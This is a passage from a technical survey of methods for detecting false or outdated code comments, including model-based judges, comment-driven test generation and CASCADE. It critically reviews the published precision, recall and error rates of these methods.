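A language model prompted to judge whether a comment matches its code (an LLM judge) needs no training examples, can work in any programming language it knows, and can explain its verdict. But it finds something wrong with nearly every function. When Xu and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B to identify any inconsistencies or information mismatches between a function and its documentation, it flagged 94% of 52 Python functions. Nearly all documentation omits something, and a model asked for mismatches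 will report the omission. Xu and colleagues also suspect that models tend to give the answer the user seems to expect.

Telling the model to ignore omissions didn't help. One prompt defined over-promises, direct mismatches and under-promises, told the model not to report under-promises, and asked for quotations and an explanation. The flag rate with this prompt was 98%.

DocPrism, their detector, lets the model report omissions and then throws them away. The model fills in a form, starting with a short summary of the documentation and another of the code. It then answers three yes-or-no questions, and after each one it lists any problems it found:

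- "Is any core part of the documentation not implemented in the code?"
- "Does the code correctly implement what is mentioned in the documentation?"
- "Is some code not documented or mentioned in the documentation?"

The model lists omissions under the last question, and an ordinary program then deletes those entries and reports the rest. The model never has to remember a definition or hold back a finding, because each question appears where it is needed.

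On the same 52 functions, this cut the flag rate from 98% to 14% and raised accuracy from 14% to 94%. Filtering alone left the flag rate at 48%. In that version, the model labelled its own findings using definitions given earlier in the prompt, and the program deleted those labelled as under-promises. The rate stayed high partly because the model had labelled some omissions as over-promises.

The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks. The published scores imply that only about six of the 52 functions were inconsistent, so a detector that flagged nothing would have been about 88% accurate. Xu and colleagues also used these functions while designing the tool. The fall in the flag rate is better supported. On 1,491 functions in TypeScript, C++ and Java, the rate fell from an average of 92% to 16%. On their benchmark, with GPT-4.1 in place of Llama, it fell from 87% to 20%.

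Across the 1,615 functions in the wider evaluation, which included Python, DocPrism flagged 15% with a precision of 0.62. Recall could also be measured on 124 Python functions, because two people had labelled all of them. DocPrism found 9 of the 14 inconsistent ones and raised 5 false alarms.

Nearly all the false alarms in Python occurred because the model wasn't given the relevant code. For example, a function in the Requests library is documented as printing "the bug information", which it gets by calling another function, "info". The model flagged the documentation because its input didn't show what "info" returned. In the other three languages, about half of the false alarms were mistakes in reasoning. For example, documentation in Tesseract says a routine is meant to be used with another one, and the model flagged it because the routine's own code didn't implement this.

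### Judges that believe the comment

To compare a comment with code, a judge has to work out what the code does without relying on the comment. If the comment influences that step, the judge's idea of what the code does, f(M), moves towards what the comment says, g(C), and the judge can miss the contradiction.

In *CODECRASH*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave 17 language models short Python programs with an input and asked for the output, which a reader can find by tracing the code. They added comments that contradicted the code. The comments didn't change what the programs computed, but average accuracy fell by 13.5 percentage points when the models answered directly. Misleading print statements had almost the same effect, so the models were responding to English text in general, not only to comments.

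When more targeted comments gave a plausible but wrong hint about the result, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 74% to 42% on programs taken from real coding problems. These hints resemble the comments a detector is supposed to catch because they are specific, believable claims about what the function returns.

When models reasoned step by step before answering, the relative loss from wrong hints shrank from about 20% to 6%, and the loss from contradictory comments shrank from 24% to 15%. Without such reasoning, an instruction to ignore comments did little. GPT-4o's accuracy on the real coding problems was 64.5% with clean code, 45.7% with misleading comments, and 45.9% with misleading comments and the instruction.

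Models trained to reason at length gave mixed results. DeepSeek-R1 lost less than one point to wrong hints on these problems, though it wrote almost three times as much reasoning. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high-effort setting, fell from 100% to about 72%. QwQ-32B produced more than 32,000 tokens of reasoning in four of 479 cases. Lam and colleagues describe the model finding the right answer, doubting that answer because of the hint, and finally repeating "Hmm" thousands of times.

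This is indirect evidence about judges, because the models were asked to predict outputs, not to decide whether the comments were true. Being asked that question would make them more likely to doubt the comments. All of the models also date from early 2025 or before, so the size of their losses is a poor guide to how current models would do. The experiment does show that a judge's explanation can repeat the comment's account of the code even when the judge hasn't traced the code.

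### Judges that reject correct code

The opposite error is also common. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a written requirement and a Python function, and asked whether the function met the requirement. They used over 700 programming tasks, each with a correct solution and a buggy one. The requirement is comparable to a comment, although it states what the code should do, while a comment may just describe what the code does.

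They compared three prompts. The first asked only for a yes or no, the second also asked for an explanation, and the third also asked for a corrected program if the answer was no. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of correct solutions with the first prompt, 58.5% with the second, and 73.2% with the third. It accepted 2.4% of buggy solutions with the first prompt and none with the other two. Asking for more detail made GPT-4o stricter but not much better at telling correct code from buggy code.

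The choice of prompt affected other models less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 26.2% of correct solutions with the shortest prompt and 36.0% with the longest, while Mistral Small rejected slightly fewer when the prompt also asked for an explanation. But every model rejected at least about a fifth of the correct solutions under every prompt, on all three sets of tasks.

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 of the explanations for these rejections. In nearly half, the model claimed an error in the program's logic, often without giving an input that would expose it, and in 14% it relied on a requirement it had added itself. Complaints about style or speed were rare. A model judging comments could likewise add a requirement that the docstring doesn't state and then fault the code for not meeting it.

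Sometimes the explanation contradicted the verdict. GPT-4o did this 61 times in roughly 2,800 responses, and in 93% of these cases it answered no and then argued that the code was fine. Gemini 2.0 Flash did so 147 times, usually by answering yes and then describing a defect. These counts are approximate because GPT-4o also did the checking. Both prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so some of the contradictions may have occurred because the model worked out the right answer only while explaining.

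Jin and Chen reduced the false rejections by running the original program and the model's proposed correction on tests. If both behaved the same way, or only the correction failed, they changed the model's verdict to yes. Under the longest prompt, the average false rejection rate across the five models fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, but this filter also let through slightly more of the buggy programs. It relied partly on the benchmark's own tests, which already define the right answer, and ordinary comments don't come with tests.

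### When comment and code are written at once

Just-in-time detectors depend on an earlier version of the code that the comment described correctly. Nguyen and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and their training objective treats a comment as inconsistent if it relates to the removed code but not to the added code. When a model writes a new function with its docstring, no code has been removed. The retry function in the first section would be input to such a detector as one long insertion. The rule that checks for words shared with deleted code could never flag it, and CARL-CCI's list of removed tokens would be empty.

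The errors also differ. An outdated comment often contains a leftover, such as the name of a type that the method no longer uses. The docstring of the retry function has no leftovers. It describes retrying and waiting, which the code does. Only the claim that the wait doubles is false, and no changed name reveals it.

When a coding agent edits an existing function but leaves the comment unchanged, a just-in-time detector can work as intended because there is an earlier version of the code to compare against. If the agent rewrites the comment in the same step, the new comment never described the old code. It will probably share words with the newly added code, as comments that are still true typically do in the training data. The detector could therefore be more likely to miss a false comment of this kind than an outdated one.

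Post-hoc detection is the only option when there is no usable edit, and the 2020 network did about as well at it as flagging every comment would. DocChecker's F1 of 74.3% is better, but it was measured on comments that had gone out of date, and some of those still contain leftovers that a detector can find without seeing the old code. LLM judges such as DocPrism are unaffected because they never used the edit, but they still have to work out from the code alone whether the wait doubles.

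## How accurate model-written comments are, and which detectors notice

Researchers trained and tested most of the detectors in the previous section on comments written by people. Kang and colleagues checked whether such detectors also catch the false comments that language models write. They first had to label a set of generated comments by hand.

They chose 180 public methods from the Java projects in Defects4J, the collection of real bugs mentioned earlier. They showed each method, without its comment, to three models and asked for documentation, producing 540 comments. At least half of the comments from StarCoder, an open model, contained a false statement, as did a third of GPT-3.5's and a fifth of GPT-4's.

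The first author labelled every comment by comparing it with the developers' own comment, the method's code and the code of any methods it called. The second author labelled some of the comments independently, and the two then discussed them. The first author's labels matched the agreed ones in 87% of these cases, which leaves a lot of uncertainty when the measured rate of inaccurate comments is only 20%. If wrong labels were equally common among accurate and inaccurate comments, the true rate would be about 10%. If the first author mostly overlooked errors, it would be above 20%. Kang and colleagues don't report which kind of mistake was more common.

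Their choice of methods probably raised the rates. They picked the methods with the longest human comments, partly because a detailed comment makes labelling easier. These methods tend to have more to describe, and a comment that makes more claims is more likely to fail a yes-or-no standard.

### Four kinds of false statement

Kang and colleagues sorted GPT-3.5's errors into four kinds, with an example of each:

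| Kind of error | What the comment said | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Invented intent | A setting accepts any compression method in the project's list | The developers' comment names only four supported methods |
| Invented reference | A method returns all the options added with "addOption" | The relevant classes have no method called "addOption" |
| Missing context | A returned object includes start and end locations in the source code | The object's class has no such fields |
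| Misdescribed code | A method throws an exception if a parameter isn't positive | The method returns "not a number" (NaN) |

The misdescribed method from the first section does a calculation with the Gamma distribution. The model's prompt included the line that sets the result to NaN. A programmer who believed the comment would write code to catch the exception, but no exception would occur, and the NaN could spread into later calculations without warning.

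The two more common kinds of error, missing context and misdescribed code, both concern what the code does, so a programmer can check them by reading or running it. Checking for missing context means opening other files. Kang and colleagues think that invented intents and invented references usually need outside knowledge to verify. This is true of the compression example, because neither the method nor its class shows the restriction to four methods. But references seem easier to check than Kang and colleagues suggest, since searching the project for "addOption" would be enough.

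Invented intent also means something different when a model has written the code itself, because the only human intention the comment can then misstate is what the user asked for.

*ReFEree* (Bae, Na and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mixture in 300 summaries of Python and Java functions by Qwen-Coder, CodeLlama and GPT-4. Of the errors, 35% misdescribed what the code does, 15% gave a wrong type and 14% a wrong name. The other large group, 33%, were irrelevant or unsupported statements, such as a purpose that nobody could confirm from the code. The annotators counted these as factual errors, but a detector that looks only for contradictions would miss them because they don't clearly contradict anything.

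### Nine detectors and no significant result

Kang and colleagues then ran nine techniques on the 141 GPT-3.5 comments that they could label unambiguously. They used Welch's t-test to compare each technique's average output on accurate and inaccurate comments. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the technique's output had no relation to accuracy. Researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05.

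| Technique | What it compares or asks | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| DocChecker | Comment and code, after training on outdated comments | 0.735 |
| DeepJIT, post-hoc | Comment and code, after training on outdated comments | 0.207 |
| GPT-3.5, direct answer | Whether comment and code are consistent | 0.249 |
| GPT-3.5, with reasoning | The same question, answered step by step | 0.168 |
| BLEU | Word sequences shared with the developers' comment | 0.385 |
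| SentenceBERT | Similarity in meaning to the developers' comment | 0.177 |
| CodeT5 | Similarity between vectors for comment and code | 0.669 |
| CodeBERT | Similarity between vectors for comment and code | 0.254 |
| CID | Whether an answer about software is wrong | 0.747 |

The techniques probably failed for different reasons. DeepJIT had done little better than chance in its post-hoc setting on a cleaned sample of human comments, so its failure is little evidence about model-written comments in particular. DocChecker had done better, but on outdated comments, which can often be detected by leftover names that no longer match the code. A model that has just read the code usually gets the names right, as GPT-3.5 did in the Gamma example.

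BLEU and SentenceBERT have the advantage of using the developers' comment as a reference, but they measure overall similarity. Changing "returns" to "throws" in a long comment makes it false but barely changes its wording. GPT-3.5 was judging its own comments, so it may have made the same mistake about the code when writing them and when judging them. It was also a weak judge by current standards.

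A non-significant result doesn't prove there is no relation, and 141 comments is a small sample. A detector's AUC is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen false comment as more suspicious than a randomly chosen accurate one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. By a rough calculation, if a third of the 141 comments were false, the t-test had about an 80% chance of giving a significant result for a detector with an AUC of 0.64 and would often have missed a weaker one.

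However, the sample is large enough to rule out good performance. If DocChecker had classified 72% of these comments correctly, as it did on JITDATA, its p-value would almost certainly have been below 0.001. Its ability to detect outdated comments therefore didn't fully carry over.

Weak results can be unstable. For example, CodeBERT's AUC looked fairly high on the GPT-3.5 comments but was 0.35 on StarCoder's, which means it tended to rate StarCoder's accurate comments as worse than the inaccurate ones.

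### Larger tests of the detectors

Bae and colleagues used many more examples, 1,825 functions in Python and 230 in Java. They thought ordinary summaries contained too few errors to test a detector properly, so they told ChatGPT to put at least one false sentence in each summary. Three language models voted on a label for each summary, and three people then corrected the labels. A correlation of 1 would mean that a detector's scores followed the labels perfectly, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

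On the Python functions, BLEU and similar measures of shared wording had correlations of 0.02 to 0.04. LLM judges reached about 0.4 in Python and 0.36 to 0.41 in Java. A correlation that strong would probably have shown up in the 141 comments too, so the small sample doesn't fully explain GPT-3.5's failure there. The later judges may have been better, or errors planted on request may be easier to spot than ones a model makes by accident. The labelling may also have favoured the judges, because language models proposed the labels first.

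ReFEree, Bae and colleagues' detector, checks a summary one sentence at a time. It first collects the definitions of functions, classes and variables the code refers to, then asks a language model whether the sentence has a wrong name, a wrong type, a wrong description of behaviour or irrelevant content. It reached correlations of 0.46 in Python and 0.48 in Java. Without the collected definitions, these fell to 0.40 and 0.44, so in Python the definitions accounted for nearly all of its advantage over the other judges.

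Splitting the question up also helped with errors that nobody had planted. In *ETF*, Maharaj, Munigala and colleagues (2024) had experts label 411 summaries that seven open models had written of Java methods, then asked GPT-4o directly whether each summary was false. Its average F1 across the false and accurate summaries was 0.28. A judge that called every summary false would have scored 0.24, so GPT-4o probably flagged nearly everything, as Llama did when Xu and colleagues gave it a plain prompt.

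Maharaj and colleagues' method lists the classes, variables and other named things in a summary and searches the code for each one. For each name it finds, it prompts the model to check whether the summary describes that thing correctly. This raised GPT-4o's F1 to 0.73. The method can still go wrong when a summary harmlessly rewords a name, such as "prepared statement" for the class "PreparedStatement".

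Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025), in *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation*, tested 26 automatic measures on commit messages, the short descriptions that programmers attach to their changes. Some measures used a model's confidence in each word, and others used which parts of the code had most influenced the message. The best single measure had an AUC of 0.62, and a combination reached 0.75. But the combination labelled only 78% of the messages correctly. Approving every message would have been about as accurate, since about 79% had no false or unfounded content. Liu and colleagues also appear to have fitted the combination to the same messages they scored it on, which would make 0.75 too high.

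### Error rates since 2024

Kang's rates are for models that are now several generations old. Later researchers have mostly counted "hallucinations", a broader category that includes both statements that contradict the code and statements that have no basis in it.

Maharaj and colleagues found that 31.6% of the summaries they labelled described at least one thing in the code wrongly. Only about 3% of the individual descriptions were wrong, but the average summary had 24 descriptions to check. Their prompt also asked for each method's "business purpose", which often isn't clear from the code, so the prompt encouraged guessing.

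Liu and colleagues labelled 268 commit messages from each of three small models they had trained for the task. Between 14.2% and 21.6% of the messages contained hallucinations, and most of these contradicted the code change. According to one message, a change fixed a recovery feature "for protocol version 3", but the new code applied only to versions below 3. The two annotators found it hard to agree on labels. In a second practice round, their Cohen's kappa was only 0.38, though it rose to 0.96 after discussion. They also marked between 6% and 16% of each model's messages as impossible to judge without more knowledge of the project.

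Longer answers seem to contain errors more often. In *RubberDuckBench* (2026), language models answered 15 questions about code, and on average 58.3% of their answers contained a hallucination. OpenAI's o3 was among the best models overall but hallucinated in 10 of its 15 answers, while Grok 4 did so in 6. With so few questions, these differences between models could easily be due to chance.

The rate also depends on how predictable the code is. Wan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLM-based Code Summarization*, had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B summarize real code and versions whose meaning they had altered to provoke errors. Its hallucination rate was 17% on the real code and 97% on the altered code. Their detector had an F1 of 0.95 on this model's summaries, but that is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the summaries described altered code. On the altered code alone,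 a detector that flagged every summary would have an F1 of about 0.98.

A model that fails this badly on altered code is probably describing what such code usually does. Maharaj and colleagues give an example in which a method called "getJobID" ignored its input and always returned −1, but IBM's Granite-20B said it connected to a database to look up the job. They attributed 13% of the errors they studied to misleading names of this kind and 52% to the complexity of the code.

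Some recent evaluations cover newer models but don't give a rate of false statements. In *LLM-Based Code Documentation Generation and Multi-Judge Evaluation* (Ghrab, Dhieb and colleagues, 2026), four language models graded documentation by eight others on a scale from 1 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 4.63 for accuracy and GPT-5-nano got 3.55. Nobody checked the grades against human labels, and it is unclear how many false statements a grade of 3.55 implies. It is also unclear whether a high hallucination grade is good or bad, because the scoring formula lowers a model's total when this grade is high, but the discussion of the results treats a high grade as good.

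Other researchers test whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the code. *SONAR* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) has a model write a function from a summary alone, then runs that function and the original on many generated inputs and counts how often the outputs match. Eghbali and colleagues use a similar test and explicitly distinguish documentation that doesn't contradict the code from documentation that describes it completely. Their docstrings were complete enough to rebuild the function in 53.4% of cases. The other 46.6% weren't necessarily false, because a docstring can also fail this test by leaving something out.

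### When the model describes its own code

Kang, Maharaj and their colleagues measured how well models describe other people's code. Describing their own code could be easier for models. A model that has just written a function has the user's request in its context and chose many of the names itself, so the names should mislead it less often.

But when a model makes a small mistake in its own code, the result can resemble the altered code in Wan and colleagues' experiment. The function looks like a familiar one and has a sensible name, but it does something slightly different. For example, the loop in the first section's retry function resembles many loops that double the wait, so a model that described the usual behaviour would get this one wrong.

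*Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) has the closest measurement for a recent model. Claude Sonnet wrote all 21,000 lines of a tool that recovers data formats from compiled Apple software, and answered the user's questions as it worked. Leith split its replies into separate statements and had two models, Claude and OpenAI's Codex, check them against the code and the project's records. Claude judged 91.1% of Sonnet's explanations of how existing code worked to be accurate, and Codex judged 89.5% to be accurate. A researcher checked a sample and agreed with 98% of the verdicts on explanations. Between a fifth and a quarter of whole replies contained an error when other factual claims were also counted.

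These percentages look better than GPT-4's in 2024, but they apply to single explanations. A comment with three explanations, each 91% likely to be right, would have about a one in four chance of containing a false one if the errors were independent. Models may still have improved, because Leith's project was the only one studied and involved unusually difficult reverse engineering. The explanations also came from conversations about existing code, whereas a model usually writes a docstring before the function body.

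## Methods that turn a comment into rules or tests

The detectors in the previous two sections mostly infer what the code does from its text. Other methods take a specific claim from the comment and check the program against it, usually by running the program. These methods don't need an earlier version of the code, so in principle they can check a function that a model has just written.

### Fixed rules for locks and null values

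When Tan and colleagues built iComment in 2007, software could hardly interpret free English text, so they limited the tool to two subjects, locks and the order of function calls. They also ignored comments that only explain code, such as "Find out where the IO space is", because these sit next to the code and are usually right. iComment looks for comments that impose a requirement, often with words like "must" or "should", and matches each to one of 12 templates. One template is for the rule that a program must claim a resource R, such as a lock, before entering a function F.

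A decision tree chooses the template by classifying the sentence with a series of simple tests. Tan and colleagues trained it on comments they had labelled by hand, on average 18% of the relevant comments in each program. The name of the lock then comes from grammatical analysis of the sentence, and the name of the function usually comes from the code next to the comment.

iComment doesn't run the program to check a rule. It traces possible paths through the source code from the program's entry points and counts the places that obey the rule and the places that break it. These counts also help to decide whether the comment or the code is wrong. With the thresholds that Tan and colleagues suggest, iComment reports a probable bug if more than 80% of the relevant places obey the rule, and a probable bad comment if fewer than 25% do. In between, it reports nothing. A requirement that most of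 the program obeys is probably a real one. For a function that a model has just written there may be no callers to count, and this evidence is missing.

iComment extracted 1,832 rules from four large programs and produced 98 reports, 60 of which identified the real inconsistencies mentioned in the first section. The programs contained about 1.8 million lines of comments, so it found roughly one rule per thousand lines. Its reports were fairly reliable, but it could check only a tiny part of the comments.

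Tan, Marinov and colleagues (2012), in *@tComment*, used tests instead. (Shin Hwei Tan led this work. Lin Tan, who had led the work on iComment, was a co-author.) They chose claims about null, the value Java uses for a missing object, which about a quarter of the Javadoc comments in their seven projects mentioned. The tool, @tComment, reads these comments with a few crude rules:

- If "not", "never" or a similar word appears within three words of "null" in the description of a parameter, the method should throw an exception when it receives null.
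- If "null" appears without such a word nearby, the method should run normally.
- If a @throws tag links null to a particular exception, the method should throw that one.

A modified version of Randoop, a program that generates random tests, then strings together method calls, passes null about 60% of the time, and compares the results with these expectations. In the date library JodaTime, for example, a comment described a parameter as "not null", but the method accepted null without throwing an exception. Randoop would normally have discarded this test because nothing had gone wrong. The test mattered only because its result contradicted the comment, which the developers later changed.

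@tComment raised 68 alarms. Of these, 29 pointed to real inconsistencies, each in a different method, and 39 were false. Developers had fixed five of the inconsistencies by publication, four by changing the comment and one by changing the code. The tool did best when a comment implied an exception and none occurred, with 22 of 30 alarms correct. When a comment allowed null and the method threw an exception, only 4 of 34 were correct.

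@tComment misread the comment on the method under test in 11 of the 39 false alarms. For instance, it took "if non-null, used to permit documents to be collected" to forbid null. In the other 28, the exception usually came from a different parameter or from a null that an earlier call in the same test had stored. The random tests reached only 433 of the 2,479 claims that @tComment had extracted.

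Some claims in comments are ambiguous. "Must not be null" may mean that the method throws an exception when passed null, or only that callers shouldn't pass null because the method could then do anything. Tan and colleagues chose the stricter reading because the projects they studied were mostly libraries, which can't rely on callers to follow instructions. Running the code can't show which reading is right.

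Jdoctor, a later tool that Kiecker and colleagues describe, applies the same strategy to other conditions on a method's inputs and results. It reads only @param, @return and @throws tags, so it can't check a method's main description.

### Language models as readers

Language models can extract claims from comments in almost any wording, so newer systems don't need fixed templates. Some use a model to interpret the comment and conventional program analysis to check the code. RustC4, for example, combines a language model with static checks for Rust code.

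*Detecting Code-Comment Inconsistencies in Smart Contracts by Combining LLM and Program Analysis* describes SmartComment, which does something similar for smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. SmartComment uses a language model to simulate a conversation between a code reviewer and a developer to find possible inconsistencies.

 

In SmartComment, program analysis gathers the relevant code before the language model runs, and afterwards generates and compares variants of the program to confirm each finding. SmartComment found 203 valid inconsistencies in 1,000 real contracts, and its precision of 79.9% implies about 51 false alarms. Program analysis raised the F1 from 58.7% to 81.3%, so the language model was much less reliable on its own.

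Tests can also start from the code. In *METAMON*, Lee, An and Yoo (2025) used EvoSuite, an automatic test generator, to record what Java methods return for various inputs, then asked GPT-3.5 whether each result agreed with the method's documentation. In one example, a method is supposed to extract the package name from a Java class name, so "line.separator" should give "line". A bug they had planted made it return "ine", which EvoSuite recorded as the result. The model had to notice that this didn't fit the documentation.

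Lee and colleagues also asked the model about the opposite result, in this case that the method does not return "ine". A consistent model should accept one version and reject the other. They asked each version five times, allowed the answer "undecidable", and combined the answers into a score. The reversed question made a large difference, since without it a low score was no better than chance at identifying wrong results.

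On 9,482 tests, half of which recorded the effects of planted bugs, METAMON had a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.48. If only 11.6% of the recorded results had been wrong, the same error rates would give a precision of about 0.25. Most tests scored zero because the model's answers were inconclusive or cancelled out. EvoSuite chooses inputs by exploring the code alone, so it may not test behavior that the comment describes but the code lacks entirely.

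### Document testing

Kang and colleagues start from the comment instead. After nine existing techniques had failed on the model-written comments they had labelled, they developed a method called document testing, which has four steps:

1. A language model receives the comment along with the method's name and inputs. It lists the testable claims in the form "WHEN [condition], THEN the method does [behavior]".
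2. The model writes three tests for each claim. To help it write tests that compile, the prompt includes the name of the class, the code for creating objects of that class, and example tests from the project.
3. An ordinary program inserts each test into the most similar test file in the project and runs it.
4. The comment receives a score based on how many tests passed and failed. Tests that don't compile are ignored.

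The prompt leaves out the body of the method. A model given the body might write tests for what the code does instead of what the comment claims, and those tests would pass even if the comment were false.

In one successful case, GPT-3.5 commented that a method returns null for an unrecognised column key. The test looked up a value in a column called "UnknownCol" and expected null, but the method threw an exception. From the failed test, a programmer can see which clause of the comment is wrong and an input that proves it.

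Other tests fail because they are faulty. One test failed because it tried to read a file that didn't exist, even though the comment was accurate. Another comment said only that a method was deprecated, meaning that programmers should stop using it because a later version may remove it. The model invented the claim that calling the method would have no effect, and the test of this claim failed. Kang and colleagues therefore don't treat one failure as proof that a comment is inaccurate. They assume only that tests pass more often for accurate comments than for inaccurate ones.

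### How much a failed test should count

Let p₁ be the probability that a test passes if the comment is accurate, and p₂ the probability that it passes if the comment is inaccurate, with p₁ > p₂. The odds that a comment is accurate are the probability that it is accurate divided by the probability that it isn't. By Bayes' rule, a passing test multiplies these odds by p₁/p₂, and a failing test multiplies them by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂). If the tests are independent, then

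$$\text{odds after testing} = \text{odds before} \times \left(\frac{p_1}{p_2}\right)^{n_{\text{pass}}} \left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_2}\right)^{n_{\text{fail}}}$$

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The odds before testing are assumed to be the same for every comment, so they don't affect the ranking and can be dropped. Dividing by log(p₁/p₂), which is positive, then gives a simple score:

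$$\text{score} = n_{\text{pass}} - w\, n_{\text{fail}}, \qquad w = \frac{\log\frac{1-p_2}{1-p_1}}{\log\frac{p_1}{p_2}}$$

Suppose that tests pass 80% of the time for accurate comments and 60% of the time for inaccurate ones. A pass then multiplies the odds by 1.33 and a failure halves them, so w is about 2.4, and one failure outweighs two passes. (Kang and colleagues print the fraction for w upside down, which would give 0.42 and make a failure count for less than a pass. This doesn't affect their results, because they tried a range of values for w instead of calculating it.)

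In their experiments, the score worked best when w was above 10, probably because one false statement makes a whole comment inaccurate, while tests of its true statements still pass. For example, suppose a comment makes ten claims, one of them false, and each claim has three tests that all give the right result. Then 27 tests pass and 3 fail. With w at 2.4, this comment scores about 20. An accurate comment with only two claims would pass all six of its tests and score 6, so the inaccurate comment would look more trustworthy. With w at 10, the inaccurate comment scores −3 and ranks below the accurate one. The number of passes depends heavily on how many claims a comment makes, so it is most useful for breaking ties.

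The best AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This figure covers only false claims about behaviour, because Kang and colleagues excluded comments that were inaccurate for other reasons, such as an invented intent. The AUC was 0.63 on comments generated by StarCoder.

These results are modest, but GPT-3.5 wrote both the comments and the tests. It showed no significant ability to tell whether the same comments matched the code when asked directly, so running the tests evidently added information that the model couldn't get by reading. Kang and colleagues report a p-value below 10⁻⁹ for the score, which seems too small for an AUC of 0.67 on at most 141 comments. They probably counted five repeated runs on each comment as separate observations. A single run would give a p-value closer to 0.002, which is still significant.

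They also tried the score as a filter. After rescaling it from 0 to 1, they found that rejecting comments below 0.8 would remove 46% of the inaccurate comments and keep 72% of the accurate ones. Applied to 300 comments, 100 of them inaccurate, this filter would remove 46 inaccurate comments and 56 accurate ones. Of the 198 left, 27% would be inaccurate, compared with 33% before.

### Checking the tests with regenerated code

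Kiecker and colleagues designed CASCADE to deal with bad tests, which cause many of the false alarms in this kind of approach. Its first phase resembles document testing. A language model lists the behaviours that a method's documentation describes and writes a test for each. CASCADE then runs the tests on the real code. If the tests don't compile, the model gets three attempts to repair them. If they still don't compile, or if they all pass, CASCADE raises no alarm.

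If any test fails, the second phase begins. CASCADE removes the body of the method and asks the model to write a new one from the documentation. It then runs the same tests on the new code. Each test can have one of four outcomes:

| Real code | Regenerated code | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | The documentation contradicts the real code |
| Fails | Fails | The test is wrong |
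| Passes | Passes | The test found no contradiction |
| Passes | Fails | The regenerated code is wrong |

CASCADE raises an alarm only if at least one test fails on the real code and passes on the regenerated code, and no test does the reverse.

For example, the documentation for Apache's prefix-checking function, startsWithAny, wrongly says that it ignores capitalization. A test based on that claim checks whether "HELLO World!" starts with "hell" and expects true. The real code is case-sensitive, so it returns false and fails the test. Code written from the documentation ignores capitalization, so it returns true and passes. CASCADE then reports an inconsistency, unless another test gives the reverse result. The comparison happens in another function, which the test also runs.

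A bad test can also make CASCADE miss a real inconsistency. In an example from Kiecker and colleagues, the model writes a test as if the text had to start with every prefix in the list. The test calls the method with "Hello world!" and the prefixes "h", "he" and "world", and expects false. The real code would return false, because none of the lower-case prefixes matches the capital H, so the test would pass. The regenerated code would return true, so the test would fail. This is the only combination that makes CASCADE discard the whole method, so it would not report the inconsistency. Kiecker and colleagues incorrectly say that the test would fail on both versions and that CASCADE would ignore it.

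### How well CASCADE works

Kiecker and colleagues tested CASCADE on their collection of 71 false comments that developers later corrected. They compared it with several detectors, first on equal numbers of consistent and inconsistent examples, then on a set in which one example in ten was inconsistent. CASCADE and the plain prompt in the table both used GPT-4.1 mini.

| Detector | Precision, half inconsistent | Precision, one in ten inconsistent | Recall |
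|---|---|---|---|
| CASCADE | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Plain prompt with the whole class as context | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| C4RLLaMA, one line at a time | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| DocChecker, one line at a time | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.96 |

On the balanced set, CASCADE found 15 of the 71 inconsistencies and raised 2 false alarms. With only the first phase, it would have found 41 but raised 27 false alarms. Adding the check against regenerated code removed nearly all the false alarms, but also almost two-thirds of the correct detections. Most of the missed inconsistencies had tests that didn't compile or no test that would have exposed the error.

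Which method is better depends on how much a false alarm matters. When one example in ten was inconsistent, CASCADE and the plain prompt had the same F1, 0.28. CASCADE found fewer than half as many inconsistencies as the prompt, but its false alarms would waste much less of a programmer's time. CASCADE's recall of 0.21 is a serious drawback for estimating how often a model misdescribes its code, because the count of alarms would leave out most of the false comments.

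In the paired examples, when CASCADE correctly flagged a false comment, it stopped flagging the method 87% of the time once the developer's correction was in place. C4RLLaMA did so less than 50% of the time, and DocChecker at most 2%. Kiecker and colleagues suspect that these two trained detectors respond to patterns unrelated to the inconsistency. Both were trained on JITDATA, so their scores on that dataset are weak evidence that they can recognise a false comment elsewhere.

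Kiecker and colleagues also ran versions of CASCADE on open-source projects in Java, C# and Rust, mainly with the weaker model GPT-4o mini. They reported 13 previously unknown inconsistencies, 10 of which developers have since fixed. CASCADE checked 7,756 functions in the nine projects they list and raised 74 alarms, of which 44 were false and 17 were correct but too minor to report. Its precision in these projects was therefore about 41%, close to its precision when one example in ten was inconsistent.

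CASCADE found a bug in Bogus, a C# library that generates artificial data. One method is documented as returning a random whole number between two limits, but a rounding error makes it crash when the lower limit is close to the largest value that the number type can hold. In the Rust library RustQuant, the documentation of one function said that it sets a value but didn't mention that it returns the difference between the new value and the old one. The generated tests checked that it returned the new value. This is an omission rather than a contradiction by the definition in the first section, but the developers still improved the documentation.

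### What tests can't settle

Many statements in comments can't be turned into a usable test. A comment may explain what a function is for, why its author chose a certain technique, or how fast it runs. Running the function can't reveal its author's reasons, and its speed depends on the computer and the input size. If a model wrote only comments of this kind, CASCADE would flag none of them, so a useful evaluation would also report how many comments produced at least one working test.

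Passing tests don't prove that a comment is accurate either. For the retry function in the first section, a test could make every download fail, count four attempts, and pass even though the claim about doubling the wait is false. To expose the false claim, a test has to replace the download and the pause with substitutes that record what happens. Without these substitutes, the test might depend on a real network connection and fail for reasons unrelated to the comment, like the test with the missing file.

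The model can also misread the comment in the same way when it writes the tests and when it regenerates the code. Kiecker and colleagues found this among CASCADE's false alarms on the balanced set, where the documentation left something open and the model made the same wrong assumption both times. For example, a model could take "retry three times" to mean three attempts in total instead of three after the first. It would then write a test that expects three attempts and regenerate a loop that makes three. The real code would fail the test, the new code would pass, and CASCADE would raise a false alarm.

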